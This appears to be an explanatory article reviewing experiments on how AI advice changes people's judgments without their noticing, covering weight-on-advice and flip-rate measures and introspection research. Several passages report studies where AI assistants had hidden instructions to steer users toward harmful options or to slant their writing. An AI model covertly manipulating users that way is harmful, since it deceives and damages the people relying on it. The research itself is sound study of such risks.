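# Unattributed AI influence on human judgment and who is accountable for it

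## What unattributed influence is and how advice experiments measure it

Unattributed influence is a change in a person's judgment that an AI suggestion causes but the person does not credit to the AI. It can occur whenever people read an AI's output before deciding, as when a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis or an analyst's coding agent recommends a statistical method. Most such arrangements leave the final decision to the human. According to *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Asking the experts is not enough to test that assumption, because people can be wrong about what influenced them.

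A manager has to rate a job candidate from 1 to 10. Before opening the CV, she reads an AI-written summary that describes the candidate as personable but thin on technical experience and suggests a 6. She gives a 6. If she would have given an 8 without the summary, the AI has lowered her rating by two points. The hiring form has a box for her reasons, but nothing on the form records the AI's influence.

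That could have happened in three ways. The influence is *unnoticed* if she skimmed the summary, went on to the CV, and never sensed the summary's effect, so she believes the 6 came from the CV alone. It is *absorbed* if she later remembers the idea as her own, for example recalling a week afterwards that she spotted the thin technical experience herself. Memory for where an idea came from, which psychologists call source memory, can fail while memory for the idea stays intact. The influence is *unreported* if she knows that the summary lowered her score from an 8 but leaves that out, perhaps because the form has no question about it or because admitting it would make her look lazy.

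The form looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. An employer can address unreported influence by asking for honesty. It can add a question about AI to the form, promise not to penalise a yes, or discipline people who hide the AI's influence. These measures don't work on unnoticed or absorbed influence, because the manager would give an honest but wrong answer. They might even make matters worse, since the file would then contain a signed statement that the AI played no part. One kind of influence can also turn into another. A manager who could have named the summary as her source on Monday may think of its point as her own by the following week, so her answer can depend on when somebody asks.

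All of this depends on the 8 she would have given, which nobody observes. Researchers use experiments to find out what people would have decided without the advice.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists had a method for studying how advice influences people long before chatbots. In a judge-advisor experiment, a person (the judge) gives an estimate, receives one from somebody else (the advisor), and then gives a final estimate. The researcher measures how much the judge's estimate changed.

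Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People’s Advice*, put 15 questions about the dates of historical events to 30 undergraduates. One question was the year in which the Suez Canal opened. In Yaniv's sample trial the student's first answer is 1905. In the second round the screen shows that answer again, next to the estimate of "advisor K", 1830, and the student types in a final answer. The advisors were real people: for each question a computer drew one estimate at random from 50 that other students had given in an earlier study. A small cash bonus for each final answer of better than average accuracy gave the students a reason to use the advice well. (The canal opened in 1869, so a student who split the difference between 1905 and 1830 would have landed within two years of the truth.)

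On average, the students moved 27% of the way towards the advice, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than half way, even though the advisors were, if anything, slightly more accurate than they were. This habit is called egocentric discounting, and Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had already found it in earlier studies, reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. In their literature review, *Advice taking and decision-making*, Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) treated it as a general feature of how people use advice. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, still counts it among the field's most consistent findings.

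*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way toward the advice. The true figure may be lower, because the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias and because researchers in this field typically score a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

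Yaniv's explanation is that people can see their own reasons but not the advisor's. In support of this, students who knew more history, and so presumably had more reasons to draw on, gave the advice less weight (0.20, on a scale where 1 means adopting it outright) than those who knew less (0.33). If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over to AI, because "advisor K" gave only a number, while a language model can give a paragraph of argument, and people should resist advice less when it comes with reasons. Bailey and colleagues also found that, when people had no informative evidence of the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with an objective answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. Rating a job candidate is a subjective judgment. For both reasons, the classic finding that people underuse advice gives little assurance that the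 manager underused the summary.

Results are mixed on whether people discount a machine's advice more than a human's. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans. This pattern is called *algorithm aversion*. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) found instead that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, though the effect weakened among experts and when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, tried to reconcile the two findings. Jackson Lu, one of its authors, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people prefer AI only if they think it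 more capable than humans at the task and the task is not personal.

### Weight on advice

The standard measure in these experiments is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person first estimates 100, receives the advice 140 and revises the estimate to 120, the weight given to the advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20/40 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it.

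The formula fails in some ordinary situations. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. The formula therefore can't measure the effect of advice that agrees with people, which can still affect them, for instance by stopping them from thinking again. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small changes in the final answer can produce extreme weights. For example, a first estimate of 100, advice of 101 and a final answer of 103 give a weight of 3. Yaniv could accept this problem because the final answer fell between the first estimate and the advice in more than 95% of cases.

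The bigger problem with using the formula for AI is that it requires a first estimate. The manager read the summary before she had a view of the candidate. Much AI help arrives this way, as a summary at the top of the page or a draft already in the text box. A researcher could make people write down a number before they see anything, but that changes the situation under study, because they then have an estimate of their own that they can stick to.

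Experimenters can measure influence without a first estimate by controlling the advice. For example, they randomly assign people to see either 140 or 60 as advice and ask only for a final answer. This makes the two groups alike on average except for the number they saw, so a systematic difference between their answers must come from that number. If those who saw 140 answer 115 on average and those who saw 60 answer 85, an 80-point difference in advice produced a 30-point difference in answers, so the influence is 30/80 = 0.375.

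This figure sits on the same scale as the weight on advice. Suppose that each final answer is a blend of a person's own view and the advice:

final = (1 − w) × own view + w × advice

Random assignment makes the two groups' own views equal on average. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore cancels those views and leaves 30 = w × 80, so w = 0.375. Putting that value back into the equation gives an average own view of 100, even though nobody stated their view.

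An average does not show how much the advice influenced each person. An average influence of 0.375 could mean that everybody moved three-eighths of the way towards the advice, or that three people in eight adopted it outright while the other five ignored it. Yaniv's own data were uneven: students gave the advice a weight of 0.3 or less in 58% of the trials, and 0.7 or more in 22%. Similarly, a randomised experiment can show that AI summaries influenced a company's managers as a group, but not that a summary influenced a particular manager's judgment of a particular candidate.

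The result also holds only for advice similar to what the experimenter tested. In Yaniv's second experiment, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own estimates and 0.17 to advice far from them. We therefore can't use an influence of 0.375, measured with advice of 140 and 60, to predict the effect of advice of 400.

### The flip rate for two-option choices

Many decisions don't involve a number, such as whether the manager should invite the candidate back. Judge-advisor experiments also study choices like this. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had online workers predict, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, showed them one or more AI predictions with explanations, and then asked again. With only two options, a worker whose first prediction matches the advice can't move closer to it, so the experiment can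 detect a switch toward the advice only when the two differ. The design also still requires workers to give an answer before they see the advice.

Random assignment solves both problems again. The experimenter randomises the AI's *lean*, the option that it favours, and computes the flip rate:

flip rate = share choosing A when the AI leans towards A − share choosing A when it leans towards B

A flip rate of 0 means the AI's lean made no difference overall, and a rate of 1 means everyone followed it.

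If the experimenter assigns the two leans equally often, there is a shortcut. Call the share choosing A under an A-lean *p*, and the share choosing A under a B-lean *q*. People follow the lean when they choose A under an A-lean (share *p*) or B under a B-lean (share 1 − *q*). Each lean covers half of the cases, so the overall share who follow it is

s = ½p + ½(1 − q)

Doubling both sides gives 2s = p + 1 − q, so p − q = 2s − 1. The flip rate is twice the share who follow the lean, minus one.

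Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial from October 2026, used this measure on 50 professional analysts working with an AI agent. A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour on each analytical decision. The analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, which makes a flip rate of 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points. The 86% on its own overstates the effect, since analysts who paid the agent no attention whatever would still have matched a coin flip half of the time. The 72 points have a fairly direct meaning: in at least 72% of the decisions, the analyst would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. ("At least", because anybody who contrarily picks the option that the agent argues against drags the flip rate down.)

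Counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't measure how much it influences them. If an AI always recommends inviting the candidate back, and managers would invite 80% of candidates anyway, they will agree with it 80% of the time even if it changes no one's decision. The shortcut formula also fails when the AI leans towards one option more often than the other, so the full definition is needed in those cases. For example, if an AI leans towards A in 90% of cases and people choose A 90% of the time regardless of its lean, they will match the lean in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The shortcut would then give a flip rate of 0.64, when the real rate is zero.

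### The awareness gap

A study of unattributed influence needs both measured influence and the influence that people report. The awareness gap is the difference between the two, on a common scale.

Reported and measured influence are hard to put on a common scale because many surveys ask people to rate how much an AI influenced them from 1 to 7, and a 3 out of 7 can't be subtracted from 0.375. One solution is to ask people what they would have answered without the advice. In the earlier example, the group that saw 140 ended at 115 and the group that saw 60 ended at 85. Suppose the first group says, on average, that they would have answered 112 unaided, and the second group says 88. Each group reports a shift of 3 points, which makes 6 points out of the 80 between the two pieces of advice, so the reported influence is 6/80 = 0.075. The measured influence was 0.375, so the awareness gap is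 0.30. For two-option choices, the matching question is whether the person would have chosen the other option if the AI had favoured it. If 20% say yes and the flip rate is 0.72, the gap is 0.52.

A gap of this kind shows that people's accounts leave out some influence, but not whether that influence was unnoticed, absorbed or unreported. Anonymous answers and a reward for accuracy remove some motives for keeping quiet, so if a gap remains under those conditions, it suggests that the influence was unnoticed or absorbed. The gap can also be negative, if people credit an AI with more influence than it had.

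Other things people say about an AI are a poor substitute for this measurement. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) asked people whether they preferred an AI advisor whose input variables were chosen by an algorithm, by experts, or by both. People preferred the combination, but when the researchers assigned advisors at random, participants relied on all of them equally. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that personalise their advice, participants moved closer to the AI's ranking while their evaluations of the AI stayed much the same. The one exception was that people who received advice personalised to their context reported feeling more influenced when asked directly. A company that surveys its managers on whether they trust or like the summary tool will learn little about how the tool affects their ratings.

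### Influence, harm and responsibility

None of these measures shows whether the influence was harmful. Good advice should change people's judgments, and a flip rate of zero could mean that workers are ignoring a better-informed advisor. In Yaniv's first experiment, advice cut the students' average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, about 20%, and he calculated that they would have done slightly better if they had given it more weight. In his third experiment, the computer generated advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's first answer or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. Students gave the misleading half somewhat less weight than the helpful half, but still between 0.18 and 0.34, and their accuracy barely improved overall.

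Influence can also do harm. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. AI-written advice that encouraged lying increased dishonest reports, but advice that encouraged honesty did not reduce them.

The manager's 6 may well be a better rating than her 8. But if the AI's part isn't mentioned, nobody who later uses the rating can tell what it was based on. If a second manager reads the same summary and also gives a 6, the head of department will think two people reached the same view independently, when both relied on the same paragraph of AI-written text.

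*Responsibility* means deserving credit or blame for a decision, while *accountability* is the duty to explain it and bear the consequences. The manager is accountable for the rating because rating candidates is her job, even if the summary influenced her without her noticing. Whether she deserves blame for an effect she could not sense is a separate question. The firm that sold the summary tool might deserve some blame for a misleading summary and still owe the candidate no explanation.

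How responsible people *feel* is a separate question. Leib and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who took advice felt that they shared responsibility with the advisor, and other work showing that people deflect blame onto AI systems. Both findings presuppose that the person knows the advice played a part. A manager who never noticed the summary's effect has no reason to share responsibility with the AI or blame it. If asked to explain the 6, she will sincerely give reasons drawn entirely from the CV.

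## Experiments that compare reported influence with measured influence

The manager who gives a candidate a 6 and credits the CV is an invented example. Many studies measure how much an AI changes real people's decisions. Far fewer also collect those people's own views of the AI's effect on them, and several of those record whether people found the AI helpful rather than how much they think it changed their decisions.

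### Moral advice from ChatGPT

One of the earliest of these experiments dates from December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked the chatbot several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three real answers on each side to use as advice.

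They then recruited 1,851 US residents online and showed each of them one of the six answers, chosen at random, along with a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a person can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, a person can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge onto the track. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others read that it came from a moral advisor. People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it, in both versions and under both labels. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's view.

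To measure awareness, the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. That figure alone doesn't show that participants were unaware of the advice's influence, because most of those who said yes may have been right. Suppose that 100 people read an argument for the sacrifice and 60 approve of it, while 100 others read an argument against it and 40 approve. The flip rate is 0.20. If 50 people in each group would have approved with no advice, the advice changed the judgment of only ten people in each group, and 90% of participants would be right to say that they would have judged the same way without it. To test awareness, researchers need to check whether the people who say they were influenced are the ones whose judgment the advice changed.

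Krügel and colleagues checked this by working out how each person claimed they would have judged without advice. They kept the judgments of people who said they would have judged the same way and reversed the judgments of those who said they would not. In the example, people with perfect insight would produce 50 approvals in each group, leaving no effect of the advice. In the experiment, the effect remained in all four comparisons (two dilemmas, two labels) and shrank measurably in only one, where people facing the bridge version believed that a human had advised them. So for advice labelled as ChatGPT's, the awareness gap was about as large as the influence itself.

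Only 67% of participants thought that the others would have judged the same way without advice, fewer than thought so of themselves. Since 79% also considered themselves more ethical than the others, vanity may partly explain why they denied being influenced.

The study's weak point is that the researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who correctly answered two questions at the end about who had given the advice and which way it had argued. They had announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the results. But excluding people based on how they responded to the experiment can undo the balance that random assignment creates. It also removes anyone who absorbed the argument but forgot its source, and these people are especially good candidates for unattributed influence. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the published one.

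The experiment also used one hypothetical dilemma and a screenshot instead of a conversation. A later study of moral judgment, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), found that AI answers shifted people's judgments when they included reasoning but had little influence without it. Participants who read the reasoning were also more satisfied with their own answers than those in the other groups.

### Biased and accurate algorithms

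Reported and measured influence are easier to compare when the same person gets advice from two sources. If both sources change her judgment equally, and she has good insight into their influence, she should report equal influence from both, whatever scale the researcher uses.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used this approach with 120 people. On each trial, participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated the percentage that moved from left to right. They did 30 trials alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated the rightward movement by 25 percentage points on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions.

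Participants could not copy the algorithm's answer within a trial, because they saw it only after giving their own estimate and setting a slider for how much a joint answer should rely on the algorithm. Any influence therefore had to show up in their own estimates on later trials. Working with the biased algorithm raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and working with the accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

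At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They reported clearly more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one, and no more from the biased one than from the erratic one. Yet the researchers found no difference between how much more biased participants had become with the biased algorithm and how much more accurate they had become with the accurate one.

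That last comparison is shaky because it depends on how one equates a gain in bias with a gain in accuracy. Glickman and Sharot did this in two ways. One method expressed each change as a percentage of the starting value, but the starting bias was close to zero, and dividing by it gave a very wide margin of error, from −1.44 to 1.90. The other standardised each person's changes across the three algorithms and gave a much more precise result, so "no detectable difference" is a fair description.

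The wording of the question may also have been ambiguous. Participants had spent 90 trials setting a slider that gave the algorithm more or less weight, and some may have thought of the slider when the researchers asked about influence. If so, those who gave the biased algorithm a lower rating could have been honestly reporting how much they chose to rely on it, and left out the drift in their own estimates because nobody had pointed it out.

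In another experiment in the same paper, fifty people judged whether arrays of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that was biased towards "sad" and could change their own. They switched on 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, also drifted towards "more sad", from 50% at the start to 61% in the last block. People can remember switching an answer, but no single moment marks a gradual drift, which may be why they leave it out of their accounts.

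### Product summaries and anchoring

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the manager's summary, the AI-written paragraph that Amazon places above customer reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the product description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments and keeping the rest of the wording, and they selected positive or negative reviews to match. They measured a source's influence as the change in a person's rating after reading it, counted as positive if the rating moved in the direction of the text.

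AI summaries moved ratings by about 0.6 of a point on average. Reviews were at least as influential overall, and clearly more influential when the two disagreed. A summary shifted attitudes by roughly 0.9 of a point when people read it before the reviews, but by only 0.4 when they read it afterwards. Reviews had much the same effect in either position.

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. People tended to rank a source higher when it had influenced them more, though the correlations were modest (around 0.22 to 0.25). Between the summary and the reviews, they ranked the more influential one higher about two-thirds of the time. When they got the order wrong, they usually underrated the AI summary. According to Wang and colleagues, AI summaries had the larger influence in about 27–28% of cases, but people ranked them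 above the reviews in only 15.6%.

The paper gives 27–28% both as the share of cases in which the AI had more influence than the reviews and as the share in which it had more influence but people favoured the reviews. Both can't be true of the same set of cases, because people sometimes correctly ranked the AI first. If all of the paper's percentages have the same base, the AI had more influence in about 38% of cases, and the gap between reported and measured influence is wider than it appears from the headline figures. On either reading, people wrongly favoured the reviews at least five times as often as they wrongly favoured the AI.

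Some of this has two innocent explanations. A person who puts human reviews first on principle will make nearly all of her mistakes in their favor (one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI"). And when the summary and the reviews agree, whichever comes first accounts for most of the change in the rating. Someone who reads that a camera is bad, lowers her rating, and then reads four reviews that give the details may reasonably call the reviews more helpful, even though her rating could hardly fall any further. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it before they saw the data.

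Wang and colleagues explain the effect of order by anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to stay close to the first value or impression. Tversky and Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. A 55-point difference on the wheel produced a 20-point difference in the median answers, an influence of 20/55 = 0.36. People in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues moved a similar distance towards real advice, 39% of the way, although Tversky and Kahneman's participants could see that their number came from a wheel.

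Anchoring would help explain why people leave an AI out of their accounts. Someone who starts from a suggested 6 and adjusts it while reading the CV is thinking about the CV the whole time, so the 6 may not feel like advice. But anchoring can't explain all of the results. An earlier impression weakened the effect of the AI summaries but not that of the reviews, so what people thought of the source mattered too. Krügel's participants read an argument, which can change people's minds without any anchor. Glickman and Sharot's participants committed themselves before they saw each answer, so the change in their estimates looks more like learning from repeated exposure.

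### Wrong answers and hidden objectives

Two other groups of researchers measured influence carefully but asked people little or nothing about whether they were aware of it. Their results are still relevant because they show what people do and feel while an AI is misleading them.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could answer "I don't know" to any of them. The researchers picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice can't count as sensible delegation.

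In four of the experiments, participants chose whether to see the AI's answer. In the last, with 853 people, the answer appeared automatically, as a search summary or an autocomplete suggestion does. People without AI declined to answer 35% of the time, compared with 1% for those shown an AI answer. Paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised the rate among those shown an AI answer to only 7%. When no money was at stake, accuracy fell from 27% without AI to 7% with it, so the AI must have displaced some answers that people would have got right. One of the earlier experiments asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

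Participants presumably knew that they were using the AI's answer, but they may not have realized that they would have given no answer without it. This is a guess, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask. Ordinary questions about influence would not detect such an effect. A doctor who says "the AI suggested this diagnosis" has reported where the diagnosis came from, but not that she would otherwise have ordered another test.

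In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to chat with one of three AI assistants about imaginary decisions, either financial (which product to buy) or emotional (how to handle a conflict). One assistant tried to help. Another had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated four options before and after the chat. Adding the tactics made almost no difference to the results. In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper reports both figures). In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the helpful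 one.

Between 76% and 87% of users still called the manipulative assistants helpful, depending on the assistant and the topic, compared with 98% and 87% for the honest assistant on the two topics. Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the assistants' intentions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the assistants influenced them. Somebody can find an assistant helpful and still suspect it of pushing a product. The researchers never asked directly about ulterior motives, yet 29% of those who faced the tactical assistant in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of one. A direct question might have produced more such reports. In the emotional scenarios, only about one person in ten raised the subject, and the difference from the honest assistant was not statistically significant.

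*AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that use manipulative design tricks, asked participants how aware of the tricks they had been. Those who trusted AI more complied more often and reported less awareness, but the researchers measured trust after the chat, so the chat itself may have affected it. One of the safeguards in the study reduced compliance without a measurable rise in reported awareness.

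### Studies that point the other way

AI advice does not always change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some people decided alone, some after a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, and some after a chat with another participant. The sample of 572 includes the human advisers. Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

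This result is evidence against the idea that people do whatever a fluent chatbot suggests. When the AI named a sum, it suggested about £37 on average, well above what the people it advised gave. But the result is only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect. The researchers calculated that the data favour "no difference" between AI advice and no advice by a factor of only 2.4. A rough confidence interval for the effect of AI advice runs from a £1 increase in donations to a £10 decrease, which would be a third of what people gave unaided.

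The design could also miss influence that reinforces what each participant already wanted to do. Herdağdelen and colleagues assigned the AI's lean by coin flip in their trial of professional analysts, but Maier and colleagues did not assign one. Their AI endorsed the participant's plan, outright or by building on it, in 87% of chats, while human advisers did so in 47%. (When the researchers asked the same model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 queries.) An adviser that encourages both generous and thrifty people in their existing preferences could affect both groups without changing the average.

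Participants also rated how much the advice had changed their minds, and those who had talked to the AI reported slightly more change than those who had talked to a human (2.92 against 2.43). At face value, people credited the AI with influence that didn't show up in their donations, which would be a negative awareness gap. But the difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the many participants who had mistaken their human adviser for a machine, so it is weak evidence of such a gap.

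*Annie, Are You Okay?* found that an AI influenced people's investment rankings and that people noticed the influence. The study asked 240 people with some stock-market experience to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss them with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and then rank them again. The researchers rotated the AI's ranking through all six possible orders, regardless of what the participant had chosen. This is much like choosing the AI's lean at random, because people who reshuffled their rankings at random would, on average, have ended no closer to the AI's.

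After the chat, participants' rankings were much closer to the AI's. The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company has to move, which gives 0 for identical rankings and at most 4. The average distance from the AI's ranking fell by nearly half, from 2.65 before the chat to about 1.4 after it. When the AI tied its arguments to the participant's own job, income or household, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Participants who got these tailored arguments also reported that the AI had more influence on their ranking and their final decision.

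People's reports of influence can therefore follow the real effect, at least in comparisons between groups. People who noticed the influence were still affected by it, which weighs against safeguards that consist only of telling them about it. The study can't show whether people judged the size of the effect correctly, because it recorded reported influence only on a seven-point scale.

### The dispute over introspection

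Psychologists were debating whether people know why they do things long before chatbots existed. The sceptical position comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In its best-known example, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer raised the possibility.

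Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually cannot directly observe the causes of their own behaviour. They explain it with a plausible theory instead, much as an outsider would, and are right when the true cause happens to be plausible. This predicts that people will credit an AI when it seems like the sort of thing that ought to have influenced them, and the results fit fairly well. Glickman and Sharot's participants credited the accurate algorithm and not the biased one. Wang's participants credited human reviews over a machine's summary. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* people reported more influence when the AI talked about their own lives, a reason anyone would find plausible.

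Newell and Shanks replied to four decades of such findings in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). They concluded that most claims of unconscious influence rest on poor tests of awareness, and they set out four criteria for a good test. It should be *relevant*, with questions about what drove the behaviour, and *immediate*, so that people don't have time to forget. It should be *sensitive*, giving people the cues and opportunity they need to express whatever they know. It should also be *reliable*, meaning here that irrelevant pressures, such as the wish to look good, don't affect the answers.

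In their view, the stocking experiment fails on relevance. If shoppers worked from left to right, compared each pair with the one before, and kept the newer one if it seemed no worse, position decided only the order of the comparisons. The immediate cause of the choice would then have been a judgment about quality, and shoppers who said "quality" and denied "position" would have been describing their own thinking correctly.

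The same argument applies to the manager. If the summary's remark about thin technical experience leads her to look for gaps in the CV and she finds some, the gaps are the immediate reason for her 6, and she describes her own thinking accurately when she cites them. But without the summary she might not have looked, and would then have given the candidate an 8, so her rating is still a case of unattributed influence. Newell and Shanks could therefore be right that little influence is strictly *unconscious*, and people's explanations could still routinely leave out the AI.

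In *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes* (2025), Adam Morris and colleagues had people make many choices between options that differed in several respects. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person had given each feature, then compared the estimates with the person's own description of those weights. The descriptions were considerably more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's argument would suggest. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), Morris suggests that many failures of introspection are failures of attention, like those of viewers who count basketball passes and miss the person in a gorilla suit. If so, people might report more when they know beforehand what to watch for.

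These findings contradict the AI experiments less directly than they may seem to. Morris's participants made many similar choices and reported how much they cared about features in plain view. Someone who has read one AI summary has to report how she would have decided without it, which she has never experienced. She may know that she values technical experience over charm without knowing where she got the idea that the candidate lacks technical experience.

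### How the AI studies fare

Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure awareness of influence, and Sabour and colleagues never asked about it directly, so neither study can meet Newell and Shanks's criteria. The table gives a judgment on the other studies.

| Study | Relevant? | Immediate? | Sensitive? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Yes: asks what the same judgment would have been without advice | Yes: within a five-minute survey | Weak: only yes or no | Weak: denial makes people look principled |
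| Glickman and Sharot | Partly: "influenced" could refer to the slider | Weak: asked after all three algorithms | Fair: seven-point scale, a colour for each algorithm | Partly: same question about each, but admitting to a bad influence is harder |
| Wang and colleagues | No: asks about helpfulness | Yes: after each product | Weak: a forced ranking | Weak: some people favour humans on principle |
| Maier and colleagues | Yes: asks how far the advice changed their mind | Yes: after the decision | Fair: a single rating | Fair: nothing rewards accuracy |
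| *Annie, Are You Okay?* | Yes: asks about effects on the ranking and decision | Yes: after the second ranking | Good: several questions about one recent chat | Fair: nothing rewards accuracy |

None of the studies meets all four criteria. Among those that found a gap between reported and measured influence, Krügel's has the best question but the worst sample. Wang's experiment provides good evidence about influence, but its rankings are the weakest evidence about awareness.

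In the table, the study with the best test of awareness is also the one in which people most clearly reported the influence. Newell and Shanks would predict this, and it should lower confidence that participants in the other studies *could not* have reported more. However, it is only one study, and its AI tried to influence people unusually openly. The AI argued for its ranking throughout the chat, and the screen displayed that ranking next to the participant's own. Influence is easier to notice under those conditions than when it comes from the wording of a summary.

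Workplaces seldom meet Newell and Shanks's criteria, which describe the best conditions for finding out what people know about their own decisions. An employer who wants to know whether an AI affected a hiring decision will probably ask weeks later, in general terms, and the manager will have good reasons to say no. Experiments with crude questions may therefore be a better guide to the manager's written answer than experiments that meet the criteria.

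## Experiments on writing with AI and remembering who wrote what

In most of the experiments so far, people read an AI's advice and then gave their own answer. An AI can also supply the words people use to explain their answers. Suppose the manager has to justify her 6 in two sentences. She types "The candidate is" and the AI suggests "friendly, but has little hands-on technical experience." She accepts the suggestion and changes "friendly" to "personable". She had no view on the candidate's technical experience when she started typing, but the form now contains one above her signature. She may come to believe it, and by next week she may remember it as her own idea.

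### Opinionated autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

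People with the tool were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the side it favoured, although they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. The tool also affected their answers to a survey afterwards, in which 45% of those who had written with the favourable version said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant. 10% of those who already agreed with the tool thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it.

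Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because people who have stated an opinion tend to stick to it. The tool slightly shifted even these answers (by 14% of a standard deviation), so some participants seem to have misremembered their original opinions.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions influence people's thinking by interviewing 19 people straight after a similar task. They played back each session and paused it to ask what the person had been thinking. Suggestions had appeared whenever somebody stopped typing for a second or two, which is when writers usually work out what to say next. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said.

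Participants then checked whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort than coming up with a point. But there are many true points to make for and against social media, so if a writer accepts every suggestion she agrees with, the tool determines which points she makes. One participant had planned to write mostly about the positives but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

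Participants felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked. Yet a few could see the influence during the interview, when they had a replay that people don't get outside the laboratory. One admitted to having "deviated from my original neutral stance". This fits Morris's idea that many failures of introspection are failures of attention.

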